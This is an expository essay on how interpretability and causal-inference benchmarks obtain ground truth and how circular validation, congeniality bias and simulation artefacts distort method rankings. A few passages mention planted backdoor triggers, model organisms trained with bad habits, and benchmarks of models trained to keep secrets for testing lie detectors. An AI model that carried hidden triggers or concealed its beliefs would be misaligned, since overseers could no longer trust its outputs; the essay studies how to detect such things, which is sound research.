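# Ground truth for interpretability benchmarks and how to avoid circular validation

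## Ground truth, behavioural labels and circular validation

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network turns its input into its output. A network computes its output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, and training adjusts the numbers that govern those steps (the weights) until the outputs are good. Developers design the training but not the mechanism it produces. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases developers do not understand that mechanism either.

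Researchers have invented many methods for finding such mechanisms, and they compare the methods on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with an answer attached to each, and its *ground truth* is whatever counts as correct when researchers score a method. People can establish the ground truth for a program that recognises cats by looking at the photographs, but there is nothing comparable to look at for a method that claims to show how the program recognises them. Anyone who has the weights can print every intermediate value the network computes (its *activations*), but nobody can identify the mechanism just by reading those numbers. So the people who build benchmarks have to get their answers from somewhere else.

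A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the input sentence is positive or negative. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that is thought to carry out a task. Much of the evidence for circuits comes from the *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one input, replace an internal activation with its value on another input, and observe how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues use the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If moving one activation from the Italy prompt into the France prompt turns "Paris" into "Rome", that activation carries something the two answers depend on. The swap gives no information about what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

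### The missing answer key

In late 2022, Jessica Rumbelow described the problem of choosing between interpretability methods that disagree. One method might indicate that a cat classifier relies on ears and whiskers, while another indicates eyes and tails. Sanity checks can rule out an obviously broken method, but they don't show which of two methods that pass is right, and picking the explanation that looks more sensible to a human is not an objective test. Rumbelow suggested trying the methods on a small model that people already understand completely.

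A few months later Stephen Casper called evaluation the central problem of the field, complaining that researchers often treated hypotheses as conclusions and sometimes scored a tool on the same quantity they had optimised it for. In a stricter test, Casper and several coauthors had planted 12 hidden triggers in image classifiers and counted how often nine methods helped people pick out the right trigger in a multiple-choice test. Even with the better methods, people chose correctly less than half the time on average.

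This is an early case of *planted truth*: a mechanism, rule or behaviour that researchers build or train into a model so that they know the answer in advance. By 2025 they had several ways to plant one. Sharkey and colleagues describe compiling a simple program directly into a network's weights, and interchange intervention training, which trains an ordinary network until swapping its activations changes the output in the way a chosen algorithm predicts. Other researchers plant a behaviour instead of an algorithm. They train a *model organism*, a model with some specified (usually bad) habit, and test whether detection methods find the habit. "Model organism" can also mean a standard network that many groups study in depth, as geneticists study fruit flies, and Sharkey and colleagues use the term in this sense.

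Planting a known answer in a model gives researchers something to check a method against, but that model may not resemble the models people care about. Sharkey and colleagues worry that work on small toy models will encourage methods that fail in more realistic settings.

### A parallel from causal inference

Statisticians who study cause and effect have worked without ground truth for much longer than interpretability researchers have. In their standard framework, each unit (a patient, say, or a pupil) has two *potential outcomes*. Y_t(u) is the outcome if unit u gets the treatment, and Y_c(u) is the outcome if it gets the control. The *treatment effect* on that unit is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u). Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the fundamental problem of causal inference. If a fourth-grader spends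 a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test, nobody can observe the score that child would have got after a year of the standard programme.

Holland described two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that a unit stays the same over time and measure it under one condition and then the other, as we do when we test a light switch. A statistician can treat some units, leave others untreated, and estimate the average effect, E(Y_t) − E(Y_c), instead of the effect on each individual. Both approaches depend on assumptions that are usually untestable. So when someone proposes a new estimator (a procedure that computes a quantity such as a treatment effect from data), there is no table of true effects to check it against.

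Unlike with a fourth-grader, researchers can run a network twice on the same input, once with an activation swapped and once without, and see both potential outcomes. Strictly speaking, then, Holland's problem does not arise for a single intervention on a network. Interpretability ends up in the same predicament for a different reason. It lacks a way to get from the observed effects to the correct description of the mechanism behind them, and it isn't obvious that more interventions would provide one.

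### Behaviour and mechanism

How much the missing answer key matters depends on the type of claim. "This model will refuse any request that mentions explosives" is a claim about behaviour, which anyone can check by sending requests and counting refusals. "It refuses because this component detects the word" is a claim about mechanism. "It knows the answer is false and gives it anyway" is a claim about belief, meaning roughly what the model represents as true regardless of what it outputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, where they separate accuracies and win rates from an understanding of why a model behaves as it does.

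A *behavioural label* is a ground-truth label taken from a model's outputs, with or without an intervention on its internals. Such a label can be the target itself when the claim is about behaviour, but it is only a proxy when the claim is about mechanism or belief. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) shows how loose a proxy it can be.

Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to enumerate every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each of these allowed 535.8 different readings on average, where a reading assigns a logic gate to every neuron in a way that fits its activations. They also took two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for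 places in the network where interchange interventions would match the algorithm's predictions without error. Both algorithms matched, in 159 places altogether. The ambiguity was worse in larger networks, and training one network on several functions at once reduced it somewhat. Whether large language models behave the same way is an open question, but Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away with scale has to show that it does.

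Matching outputs, even under intervention, therefore does not identify the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related point with untrained networks. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found "activity" in a dead fish. A probe on the activations of a randomly initialised language model can still predict surprisingly well whether a film review is positive. The activations carry traces of the input words, so the probe can decode sentiment even though the network does not compute it. Showing that a property is decodable does not show that the network computes it.

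One reasonable reply is that perhaps nobody needs the one true mechanism. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it lets its user predict and control the model, and several incompatible explanations may do that equally well. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding largely by its usefulness for prediction and other practical goals. Someone who holds this view consistently can use behavioural labels, but can't claim that a high score shows what the network is "really" doing. Sharkey and colleagues' definition also requires prediction even on arbitrary inputs, while a benchmark tests a particular set of them, and two explanations that agree on that set may diverge elsewhere.

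### What agreement measures

A proxy label will sometimes be wrong. The damage depends more on whether the method being tested is wrong on the same cases than on how often the label is wrong.

Take a benchmark of yes/no questions, such as whether a component belongs to a circuit. Let e_L be the share of cases in which the label is wrong and e_M the share in which the method is wrong, both measured against a truth that nobody sees. The benchmark records only whether label and method agree. They agree when both are right, and they also agree when both are wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer. The chance that both are right is 1 − e_L − e_M + P(both wrong); the last term is there because subtracting the two error rates removes the overlap twice. Adding the cases in which both are wrong gives

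agreement = 1 − e_L − e_M + 2P(both wrong).

Suppose the labels are wrong 20% of the time.

| Method | True accuracy | Share of label errors it repeats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | none | 80% |
| Good, independent errors | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Mediocre, independent errors | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| Mediocre, copies the label's errors | 75% | all | 95% |

The method that copies every mistake in the labels scores 15 points higher than the perfect one. This is an example of *circular validation*, which means scoring a method against labels whose errors or assumptions the method shares, so that agreement is not independent evidence.

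The middle rows show that label noise alone does not make validation circular. If the errors are independent, P(both wrong) is e_L × e_M, and the score becomes 1 − e_L − e_M(1 − 2e_L). As long as e_L is below one half, a more accurate method still gets a higher expected score. The noise only shrinks the gaps between methods, here from 15 points to 9, so a benchmark needs more cases to tell two methods apart. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) derives a more general version for classifiers, in which the distortion depends on the covariance between label noise and classifier accuracy across inputs. That covariance is zero if the labels are equally noisy on every input. In practice it often isn't zero, because labellers and methods both make more errors on hard cases.

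A weaker method can outrank a stronger one by copying only some of the label's errors. This happens once its overlap with those errors exceeds the stronger method's overlap by more than half the gap in accuracy. In the example, the 75% method overtakes the 90% one when it repeats just under half of the label's mistakes.

Medical researchers know this effect well, because they often judge a new test against an older, imperfect one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test that detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96%, because its misses correlate (at 0.4) with those of the reference test. Menten and Lesaffre (2015) simulated comparisons between two tests in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*. They found that an imperfect reference strongly biased the estimated difference in accuracy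 only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. This is a particular concern for benchmarks, which compare quite different kinds of methods on one set of labels.

A high score can also be a warning sign. If labels are wrong 20% of the time, a score above 80% means that more than half of the method's mistakes fall on mislabelled cases. Checking for this requires the labels' error rate, which hardly anyone knows for claims about mechanism.

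### Three routes to circularity

When a label and the method being tested rely on the same source, both can miss whatever that source doesn't show. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, examined 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the reference label was a human reading of the same image the system analysed. One commercial product family found 92.3% of lesions when two readers of the same X-rays supplied the labels, but 47.9% when specialists supplied them from separate three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Alkhattab and Bokhary point out that hiding the system's output from the human readers would not prevent these shared errors, because they come from the image. They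 add that a same-image label is adequate if the claim is only about what the image shows. Similarly, a behavioural label is adequate if the claim is only about behaviour.

In interpretability, the shared source is often another language model or its training data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an automated researcher on Claude Opus 4.1 and compared its explanations of circuit components with those published by human experts. The published explanations were not always reliable. One component was labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the word just before, but it attended most strongly to that word in only 42% of the examples they tried. Claude could also recite one of the published circuits from memory, down to the position of individual components. Adding noise to the experimental results did eventually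 ruin the system's score on that circuit, so the system was not relying on memory alone. Still, agreement with a paper in the system's training data is weak evidence that it can discover anything.

A language model used as a judge can make the same errors as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. A judge drawn from these models marks the mistakes it shares as correct, and marks right answers as wrong when it gets the question wrong itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for accuracy. Using better judges may not fix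 this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three frontier judges from different companies, each 91–93% accurate, and found that they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

*Shared operation.* The label comes from the same procedure that the method optimises. Suppose researchers install an algorithm in a network by interchange intervention training, and a search method then looks for the place where interchange interventions succeed. If the benchmark also scores by interchange interventions, the same operation creates the label, guides the search and scores the result. A good score shows that the search can recover what such training puts in. It cannot show that successful interchange interventions are a good test of where a mechanism is located, which the XOR network puts in doubt. The benchmark also puts methods that rely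 on other kinds of evidence at a disadvantage. A similar problem arises when a method selects the components whose patching changes the output most, and a benchmark then patches everything else to see how much of the output survives. In causal inference, the general tendency of an evaluation criterion to favour estimators built on its own assumptions is called congeniality bias.

*Filtered cases.* A benchmark can also be circular when all its labels are correct, if its cases were selected with a tool similar to the methods it tests. For example, if 100 models are each trained to keep a secret and the benchmark includes only the 60 whose secret an existing detector finds, a method that works on exactly those 60 scores 100%. A better method that works on 80 of the original 100, but on only 45 of the 60 included, scores 75%. Filtering is reasonable because training sometimes fails, and a model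 that never learned its secret would be mislabelled. The problem is acute for lie detectors, which need test models whose beliefs have been verified. Without verification some labels may be false, but verifying with a tool that resembles the methods being tested biases the sample towards those methods.

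## Simulated benchmarks that favour particular estimators: IHDP and ACIC 2016

Some causal inference benchmarks have labels that are never wrong, because researchers simulate both potential outcomes for every patient and therefore know the treatment effect exactly. In the notation used above, e_L is zero, and no method can score higher by reproducing label errors. The rankings can still mislead, because whoever writes the simulation has to choose a shape for the effects, and every estimator suits some shapes better than others.

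### How IHDP was made

The best-known of these benchmarks is based on the Infant Health and Development Program (IHDP), a real experiment that offered specialist care to a random selection of premature babies with low birth weight. The care raised their scores on cognitive tests. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill turned the data into a *semi-synthetic* benchmark, which combines real inputs with simulated outcomes.

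Hill first broke the randomisation by dropping the treated children whose mothers were not white. That left 139 treated children and 608 controls, 747 in all. The two groups now differed in background, as they would in a study where nobody controlled who got the treatment. Each child kept 25 real *covariates*. Hill then replaced the real test scores with two simulated ones per child. For a child with covariates x, the average outcomes are

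control: μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β)

treated: μ₁(x) = xβ − ω

Here β is a list of weights, one per covariate. Each weight is 0 with probability 0.6, and otherwise 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with equal probability. A is a fixed offset, and ω is a constant that makes the average effect on the treated children equal to 4. An estimator has to recover τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x), the average effect among children with covariates x. Its score is the root-mean-square error of its estimates. Drawing new weights gives a new dataset with the same children, and the usual version of the benchmark has 100 such datasets.

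This pair of formulas was one of several that Hill used to compare estimates of the average effect. It was not meant to model realistically how premature babies respond to care. Machine-learning researchers adopted it a few years later. In *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021), Curth, Svensson and colleagues found that almost every new method for estimating individual effects at the major conferences was by then tested on IHDP.

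### Modelling the outcomes or modelling the effect

An *indirect* estimator models the two outcomes and subtracts one from the other. The T-learner fits two regressions, one for treated children and one for controls. The S-learner fits a single regression with treatment as an extra input, then compares its predictions with that input set to treated and to untreated.

A *direct* estimator targets the difference itself. The data don't contain this difference for any child, so the estimator needs a substitute. If a coin flip decides who gets the treatment, we can replace each treated child's outcome Y with 2Y and each control's with −2Y. Among children with the same covariates, half then contribute 2Y_t and half contribute −2Y_c, so the average is the treatment effect. Statisticians call these values *pseudo-outcomes*. Regressing them on the covariates estimates τ(x) without modelling either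 outcome. Pseudo-outcomes are very noisy, so practical versions first subtract whatever a preliminary model can predict.

Neither approach is better in general. For an indirect estimator, Curth and colleagues give the bound

error(τ) ≤ 2 × [error(μ₁) + error(μ₀)],

where each error is a mean squared error. The harder of the two outcome curves therefore limits the result. Some direct estimators can do as well as if the true differences were visible, so for them only the shape of τ matters. Imagine that test scores depend on family background in some complicated way, and the programme adds five points for everyone. The direct estimator only has to learn a constant. The indirect one has to learn two complicated curves, and its errors on them may not cancel.

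In IHDP, the treatment effect is a linear treated outcome minus an exponential control outcome, so it still contains the exponential. This makes the effect about as hard to learn as the control outcomes, and a direct estimator gains nothing by targeting it.

### The ranking reversal

Curth and colleagues noticed a result in the paper that introduced TARNet, a neural network that estimates effects indirectly. Averaged over 1,000 simulated IHDP datasets, TARNet had an error of 0.88, while the causal forest had an error of 3.8. The causal forest is a direct estimator built from decision trees, and statisticians and economists were already using it in real studies.

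TARNet is an indirect network and the causal forest is a direct forest, so the gap between them doesn't show which difference matters. Curth and colleagues added direct networks and indirect forests, and ran all the estimators on the 100-dataset version. Across all the datasets, indirect estimators beat direct ones, and networks appeared to beat forests. TARNet had a further advantage because its first layers feed both outcome predictions, and in IHDP both outcomes depend on the same weighted sum, xβ.

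The 100 datasets also differed greatly. The standard deviation of the true effect across children ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. This spread depends on the size of xβ. If we write s for xβ and ignore the offset, the effect is s − eˢ − ω. When most of the weights are zero, s stays small and eˢ is close to 1 + s, so every child has nearly the same effect, about −1 − ω. Moving s from 0 to 0.2 changes the effect by about 0.02, while moving it from 0 to 4 changes it by about 50.

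Errors grow with this spread, so an average over the 100 datasets mostly reflects a few extreme ones. These are also the least believable, because in them the programme does enormous harm to some children, which is hard to reconcile with the original trial. Forests do badly on these datasets because they predict by averaging similar cases and so can't follow a steep curve beyond the bulk of the data. Most of their error comes from a few children at the far end. On datasets with a small spread, forests did better than networks.

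Mean error can still be misleading on this benchmark. Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland (2026), in *B-SLIM*, tested five methods on IHDP and reported medians and ranks alongside the means. The DR-learner, a direct method, beat the S-learner on mean error (2.34 against 3.11) but lost to it on median error (1.62 against 1.55). Their method, B-SLIM, lost to Bayesian causal forests on 75 of the 100 datasets, but its mean error was almost identical (1.74 against 1.72). In the 25 datasets with the widest spread of effects, B-SLIM's error was lower by 0.34 on average, which nearly made up for deficits of 0.13 to 0.15 in the rest.

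In their most telling test, Curth and colleagues added the control outcome, μ₀, to the treated outcome, μ₁. This made the treatment effect, μ₁ − μ₀, equal to xβ − ω, which is linear in the covariates. The children, their covariates and the control outcomes stayed the same. Almost every conclusion about which method was better reversed. The causal forest came first throughout, the direct estimators improved, and the networks no longer had a clear advantage.

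Additive effects of this kind are the more common choice in other simulations. If Hill had used them, a decade of papers might have reported that causal forests were the strongest method.

### ACIC 2016

Simulations are suspect when the people who invent a method also write the test for it. The 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference (ACIC) held a competition meant to rule this out, in which one group made the data and other people submitted the methods. According to *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017), the organisers' own account, researchers typically compared a new method with two or three others, on simulations that might not expose every method's flaws equally.

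ACIC 2016 used 58 real covariates for 4,802 people from a study of pregnancy and birth to build 77 simulation settings. The settings varied the shape of the outcome curves, how strongly the covariates influenced treatment, how far the treated and untreated groups overlapped, and how much the treatment effect differed between people. Each setting had 100 datasets, and each team in the automated track had to analyse all 7,700 with one script. Methods that modelled the outcomes flexibly did best. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) describes a test of a language model as a data analyst on the same task, which was chosen partly because the competitors' code never became public.

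*Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021), a workshop paper, compares three of the 77 ACIC 2016 settings. The three differ only in how much the treatment effect varies. Direct estimators had a clear advantage when the effect was constant, all the methods performed similarly when it varied a little, and indirect estimators generally won when it varied a lot. This matches the theory, and it means that the overall result depends on the mix of settings. Only 2 of the 77 have a constant effect, while 32 have low variation and 43 have high variation, so an average over the whole competition should favour indirect estimators.

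Forests beat networks in all three settings, the opposite of what happened on IHDP. This was partly because the organisers converted 27 count variables into yes/no variables before simulating the outcomes, but the estimators received the original counts. Decision trees split data at thresholds, so they recover the yes/no variables easily. When Curth and van der Schaar supplied the converted variables instead, the networks improved substantially and the forests' performance did not change.

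The comparison used ten datasets from each of three settings, with every method at its standard configuration, so it is good evidence that the benchmark favours some estimators but a poor measure of how much. Separating the people who create the data from the competitors removes the temptation to rig the test, but the creators still have to choose formulas, and those choices favour some methods over others. More recently, *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) reports the same inconsistency between direct and indirect estimators across three new semi-synthetic setups, and proposes a method that combines the two. Its evaluation also includes IHDP and ACIC 2016.

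### Congeniality bias

An analyst who fits several estimators to real data has to choose one without a simulated ground truth to check them against. *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) studies the criteria people use to make this choice.

A *factual* criterion checks how well an estimator predicts the outcomes that people actually had. It can't score direct estimators, since they don't predict outcomes. It can also give a better score to an estimator whose effect estimate is worse. For example, if an estimator is 1 point too high on the treated outcome and 1 point too low on the control outcome, its effect estimate is 2 points too high. An estimator that is 5 points too high on both outcomes gets the effect exactly right but scores worse on the factual criterion.

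With a *plug-in* criterion, the analyst fits a new estimator to held-out data, uses its estimates in place of the missing true effects, and scores each candidate by its distance from those estimates. With a *pseudo-outcome* criterion, the analyst compares the candidates directly with the noisy pseudo-outcomes, without fitting a final effect model to them.

A plug-in criterion scores candidate estimators' outputs against a label that is itself an estimator's output. Curth and van der Schaar therefore expected congeniality bias, here a preference for candidates built like the plug-in. The term comes from psychology, where it means people's preference for information that fits their existing beliefs. Suppose, for example, that the true effect is 2 for younger patients and 6 for older ones, with equal numbers of each, and that the plug-in is a linear S-learner, which can only represent an effect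 that is the same for everyone.

| | Younger | Older | True error | Distance from plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Plug-in: linear S-learner | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Candidate 1: linear S-learner | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Candidate 2: flexible model | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2.24 |

Candidate 1 gets a perfect score even though its true error is twice that of candidate 2, and the true effect itself would score worse than candidate 1. The estimates from the plug-in and candidate 1 can agree this closely even if the two used entirely separate patients, because neither can represent an effect that varies. More patients would only bring their estimates closer together around the same wrong answer.

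To measure the bias, Curth and van der Schaar ran ten candidates: five estimation strategies, each with linear regression and with boosted decision trees. They wrote their own simulation to vary the complexity of the effect, the fit between the models and the data, and whether there was confounding (background characteristics that influence both treatment and outcome). They then looked only at cases where a criterion failed to pick the best candidate, and counted what it picked instead. This design is sensible because picking a candidate of the criterion's own kind is correct when that candidate is best.

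The bias was strongest for plug-ins based on the S-learner and on an extended version with treatment-covariate interactions. A plug-in based on the R-learner, the direct strategy behind the causal forest, also clearly favoured R-learners, and one based on the DR-learner favoured DR-learners less strongly. Pseudo-outcome criteria showed less bias overall, and the R and DR versions showed the least when linear regression supplied their preliminary estimates. Almost every criterion also favoured candidates that used the same regression method as the criterion, but the linear R and DR criteria chose boosted trees more often.

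*Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022), revised after the 2023 study appeared, made a larger comparison of 34 selection criteria, using 415 estimators and 78 datasets. Doubly robust criteria, which combine outcome models with a model of who gets treated, were among the best throughout, but a plain T-learner plug-in matched them. On the ACIC data, both picked estimators whose error averaged 56% above that of the best one available. The figure was 95% for an S-learner plug-in and 400% for the R-learner criterion, even though the R-learner criterion had often come closest to the ideal choice in the 2023 study.

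Mahajan and colleagues credit automated tuning for the plug-ins' success. That is plausible, since a better plug-in makes fewer errors that a candidate could share. The underlying outcome model also appears to matter more than the doubly robust correction, because the doubly robust criterion's figure rose from 56% to 93% when they built it on an S-learner instead of a T-learner.

However, 75 of the 78 datasets come from ACIC 2016, and Mahajan and colleagues had dropped the ones where the effect hardly varied, on which direct estimators had done best. A benchmark that favours indirect estimators may also favour a criterion based on one. This is unlikely to fully explain the T-learner plug-in's results, since it did equally well on two datasets modelled on real job-training data. The main comparison also doesn't show that tuning removes congeniality bias, because it measures the quality of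 the chosen estimators, not which kind a criterion picks when it errs.

### Variance as a giveaway

A related field, causal discovery, has had a stranger version of the problem. Its algorithms take data on many variables and try to infer a *causal graph*, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects. Researchers usually test the algorithms on simulated data. They generate a random graph and compute each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise.

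Take two variables, where A causes B:

A = N_A

B = 1.5A + N_B

The two noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1. A has variance 1, and B has variance 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25. If B causes C with the same weight and noise variance, C has variance 1.5² × 3.25 + 1, or about 8.3. The variance grows with every step down the chain. Guessing that the variable with the larger variance is the effect gives the right answer for A and B at any nonzero weight, without looking at how the two variables move together.

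Reisach and colleagues (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that common simulations have this property. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows never form a loop.) They defined *varsortability*, which measures how often variance increases from cause to effect. A value of 1 means it always does, and 0.5 is about what chance would give. In the simulations they examined, varsortability averaged above 0.94, compared with 0.57 in a real dataset of protein measurements. They then wrote a deliberately trivial method that sorts variables by variance and regresses each on those before it. This method performed about as well as some leading algorithms.

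In real data, variance depends on the units. If A is a length, recording it in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and reverses the guess, although the causes haven't changed. When Reisach and colleagues *standardised* the data, rescaling every variable to variance 1, the accuracy of the trivial method fell sharply, and so did that of the algorithms it had matched. Standardising only partly fixes the problem, because how well the other variables predict a given variable also tends to increase along the causal order, and rescaling doesn't affect that.

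In *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023), Ng and colleagues argue that varsortability may not be what drives these algorithms. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024) notes that they give examples where such methods do poorly despite high varsortability. Their alternative explanation is that the algorithms assume equal noise variance in every variable, and standardising breaks this assumption. In the example, dividing B by the square root of 3.25 shrinks its noise variance from 1 to 0.31, while A's stays at 1.

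With two variables, the explanations are hard to separate because equal noise guarantees that the effect has the larger variance. The difference matters more for improving the algorithms than for judging the benchmark, since under either explanation the high scores depended on a scale set by the simulation, which real data may not have.

### Stating and varying the assumptions

A defender of simulation can reply that simulated data need not be neutral, since every dataset, real or simulated, favours some method. A simulation at least lets researchers state the assumptions and change them one at a time, as Curth and colleagues accept. They want authors to say which methods a dataset favours and to compare methods that differ in only one respect, but they don't want to discourage simulated data. Curth and van der Schaar had earlier suggested that authors show how their method performs across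 conditions ranging from most to least favourable.

Balci and colleagues test B-SLIM both where its assumption holds and where it fails. B-SLIM assumes that the effect is a weighted sum of covariates and their pairwise products. This is true in one simulation, while in another the effect follows a steep S-shaped curve, which they say favours Bayesian causal forests. With 500 patients and the simpler of two baseline formulas, B-SLIM's error was 0.37 against 0.70 for Bayesian causal forests in the first case, and 0.54 against 0.42 in the second. But the comparison also depended on the score, since B-SLIM was better at ranking patients by how much they would benefit even on the S-shaped curve. Readers learn much more from these separate results than from a single average, and the reversal on IHDP would not have been a concern if the original papers had reported both versions.

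But varying the assumptions doesn't help much if researchers then average over them. ACIC 2016 varied its 77 settings carefully, yet the treatment effect is constant in only 2 of them, so that case makes up 2/77 of a single overall score. No one has argued that real treatments come in those proportions.

The reply's advice to use a direct estimator when the effect is simpler than the outcomes is also hard to apply, because it requires knowing the shape of the effect, which the analyst is trying to estimate. Knowledge of the subject can narrow this down. In medicine, for example, researchers often assume that many characteristics predict how a patient will fare but only a few predict how much the treatment will help. Realistic inputs help less. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for treatment effects on survival times, adds ten datasets with real patients' covariates to its fully synthetic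 data, but the treatments and outcomes in those ten are still simulated.

The reply is weakest for assumptions that nobody knew they were making. The ACIC organisers deliberately varied several features of their data, but not the conversion of count variables. In causal discovery, a researcher could have varied the size of the graph, the number of arrows and the strength of the effects, and stated all of it in the paper, while leaving the variance pattern intact. A method too crude to deserve a good score exposed that pattern. Such a method is easy to run, but somebody has to think of it first, and one of the most common simulations had been in use for about three years before Reisach and colleagues published theirs.

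## Real experiments as ground truth: the job-training data and later comparisons

Researchers can run a real experiment instead of simulating outcomes. If they assign a treatment at random, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the average effect, and nobody has to choose a formula for the outcomes. In the 1980s the economist Robert LaLonde used such an experiment to test the methods economists rely on when they don't have one.

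### LaLonde's test

In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work programme gave temporary jobs and training to Americans with very poor employment prospects, including welfare recipients, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and school dropouts. The programme chose among eligible applicants by lottery. LaLonde had data on 297 men who got a place and 425 who did not. In 1978, after the programme, those who got a place earned $886 more on average (in 1982 dollars).

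LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, then replaced the 425 controls with men from two national surveys, as an economist without an experiment might have done. About 16,000 came from the Current Population Survey (CPS) and 2,490 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). They were older, better educated and far better paid. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, put average earnings in 1975 at about $3,000 for the men in the experiment, $14,000 for the CPS men and $19,000 for the PSID men. They also reprint LaLonde's estimates, including these:

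| Method | Real controls | CPS men | PSID men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | $886 | −$8,870 | −$15,578 |
| Same, adjusted for age, education and race | $798 | −$4,416 | −$8,067 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975–78 | $847 | $1,714 | $425 |
| Same, adjusted for age | $856 | $195 | −$749 |
| Regression on all available covariates | $662 | −$805 | −$1,228 |

The choice of method hardly mattered with the real controls but mattered a great deal with the survey men. The regression with the most covariates gave the wrong sign for both surveys. Selection models, which also model who joins the programme, gave estimates between −$1,333 and $213. LaLonde tried narrowing the surveys to men who looked more like participants, such as those out of work in early 1976. This brought many estimates closer to the experimental result of $886, but not reliably. Tests of how well each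 model fitted the data were little help in finding the models that came near it.

The $886 doesn't depend on a regression model or a simulation formula, so an estimator can't score well by sharing its assumptions. The estimate and the benchmark do share the 297 treated men. In the simplest case,

estimate − benchmark = (treated average − survey average) − (treated average − control average) = control average − survey average.

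The estimate and the benchmark use the same treated men, who therefore cancel out when the two are compared. If those men were unusually lucky in 1978, the estimate and the benchmark are both too high, and the error can't be detected by comparing them. It affects all the estimators alike, so it doesn't distort their ranking.

### The dispute over the sample

People often join a training programme after an unusually bad year, so a single year of past earnings can be a poor guide to what they would have earned without the programme. Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, therefore kept only the 185 treated men and 260 controls with information on their 1974 earnings. These men had either joined early or been out of work before the lottery. Because the selection used only facts from before the lottery, the two groups remained comparable, but the experimental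 benchmark rose from $886 to $1,794.

Dehejia and Wahba then used each person's *propensity score*, the probability of receiving the treatment given their covariates. Among people with the same score, the treated and the untreated have the same mix of covariates. An analyst can therefore match each participant to a survey respondent with a similar score and ignore the thousands of respondents who resemble no participant. The resulting estimates were close to the benchmark. Dehejia and Wahba concluded that the method can work when the two groups overlap and the data include whatever determines who gets the treatment.

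Smith and Todd, in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that the matching estimates depended heavily on which variables went into the score and which men were in the sample. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025), they used LaLonde's men, Dehejia and Wahba's subset, and a smaller subset from an early phase of the experiment. In an earlier version of their paper, Smith and Todd found that the most robust approach was to match people and then compare changes in their earnings. This removes differences that stay constant over time, such as those between local labour markets.

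Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that Smith and Todd had applied scores built for one sample to the others. Dehejia built a new score for each combination of sample and survey, then checked sensitivity by also trying the scores built for the other samples.

| | LaLonde's men | Dehejia and Wahba's subset | Smith and Todd's subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated men | 297 | 185 | 108 |
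| Experimental benchmark | $886 | $1,794 | $2,717 |
| CPS, own score | $880 | $1,589 | $2,705 |
| CPS, other samples' scores | −$1,419 to −$473 | $1,283 to $1,867 | −$77 to $184 |
| PSID, own score | $863 | $1,869 | $2,711 |
| PSID, other samples' scores | −$37 to $247 | $1,313 to $1,991 | $417 to $1,494 |

Four of the six tailored estimates fall within $25 of the benchmark, much closer than one should expect given standard errors of $817 to $1,474. Dehejia rejects the charge of data mining because he chose the scores by how well they balanced the covariates, without using the outcomes. But the estimates for LaLonde's men move far from the benchmark under other scores, and they missed it even under ten alternative scores that balanced the covariates reasonably well.

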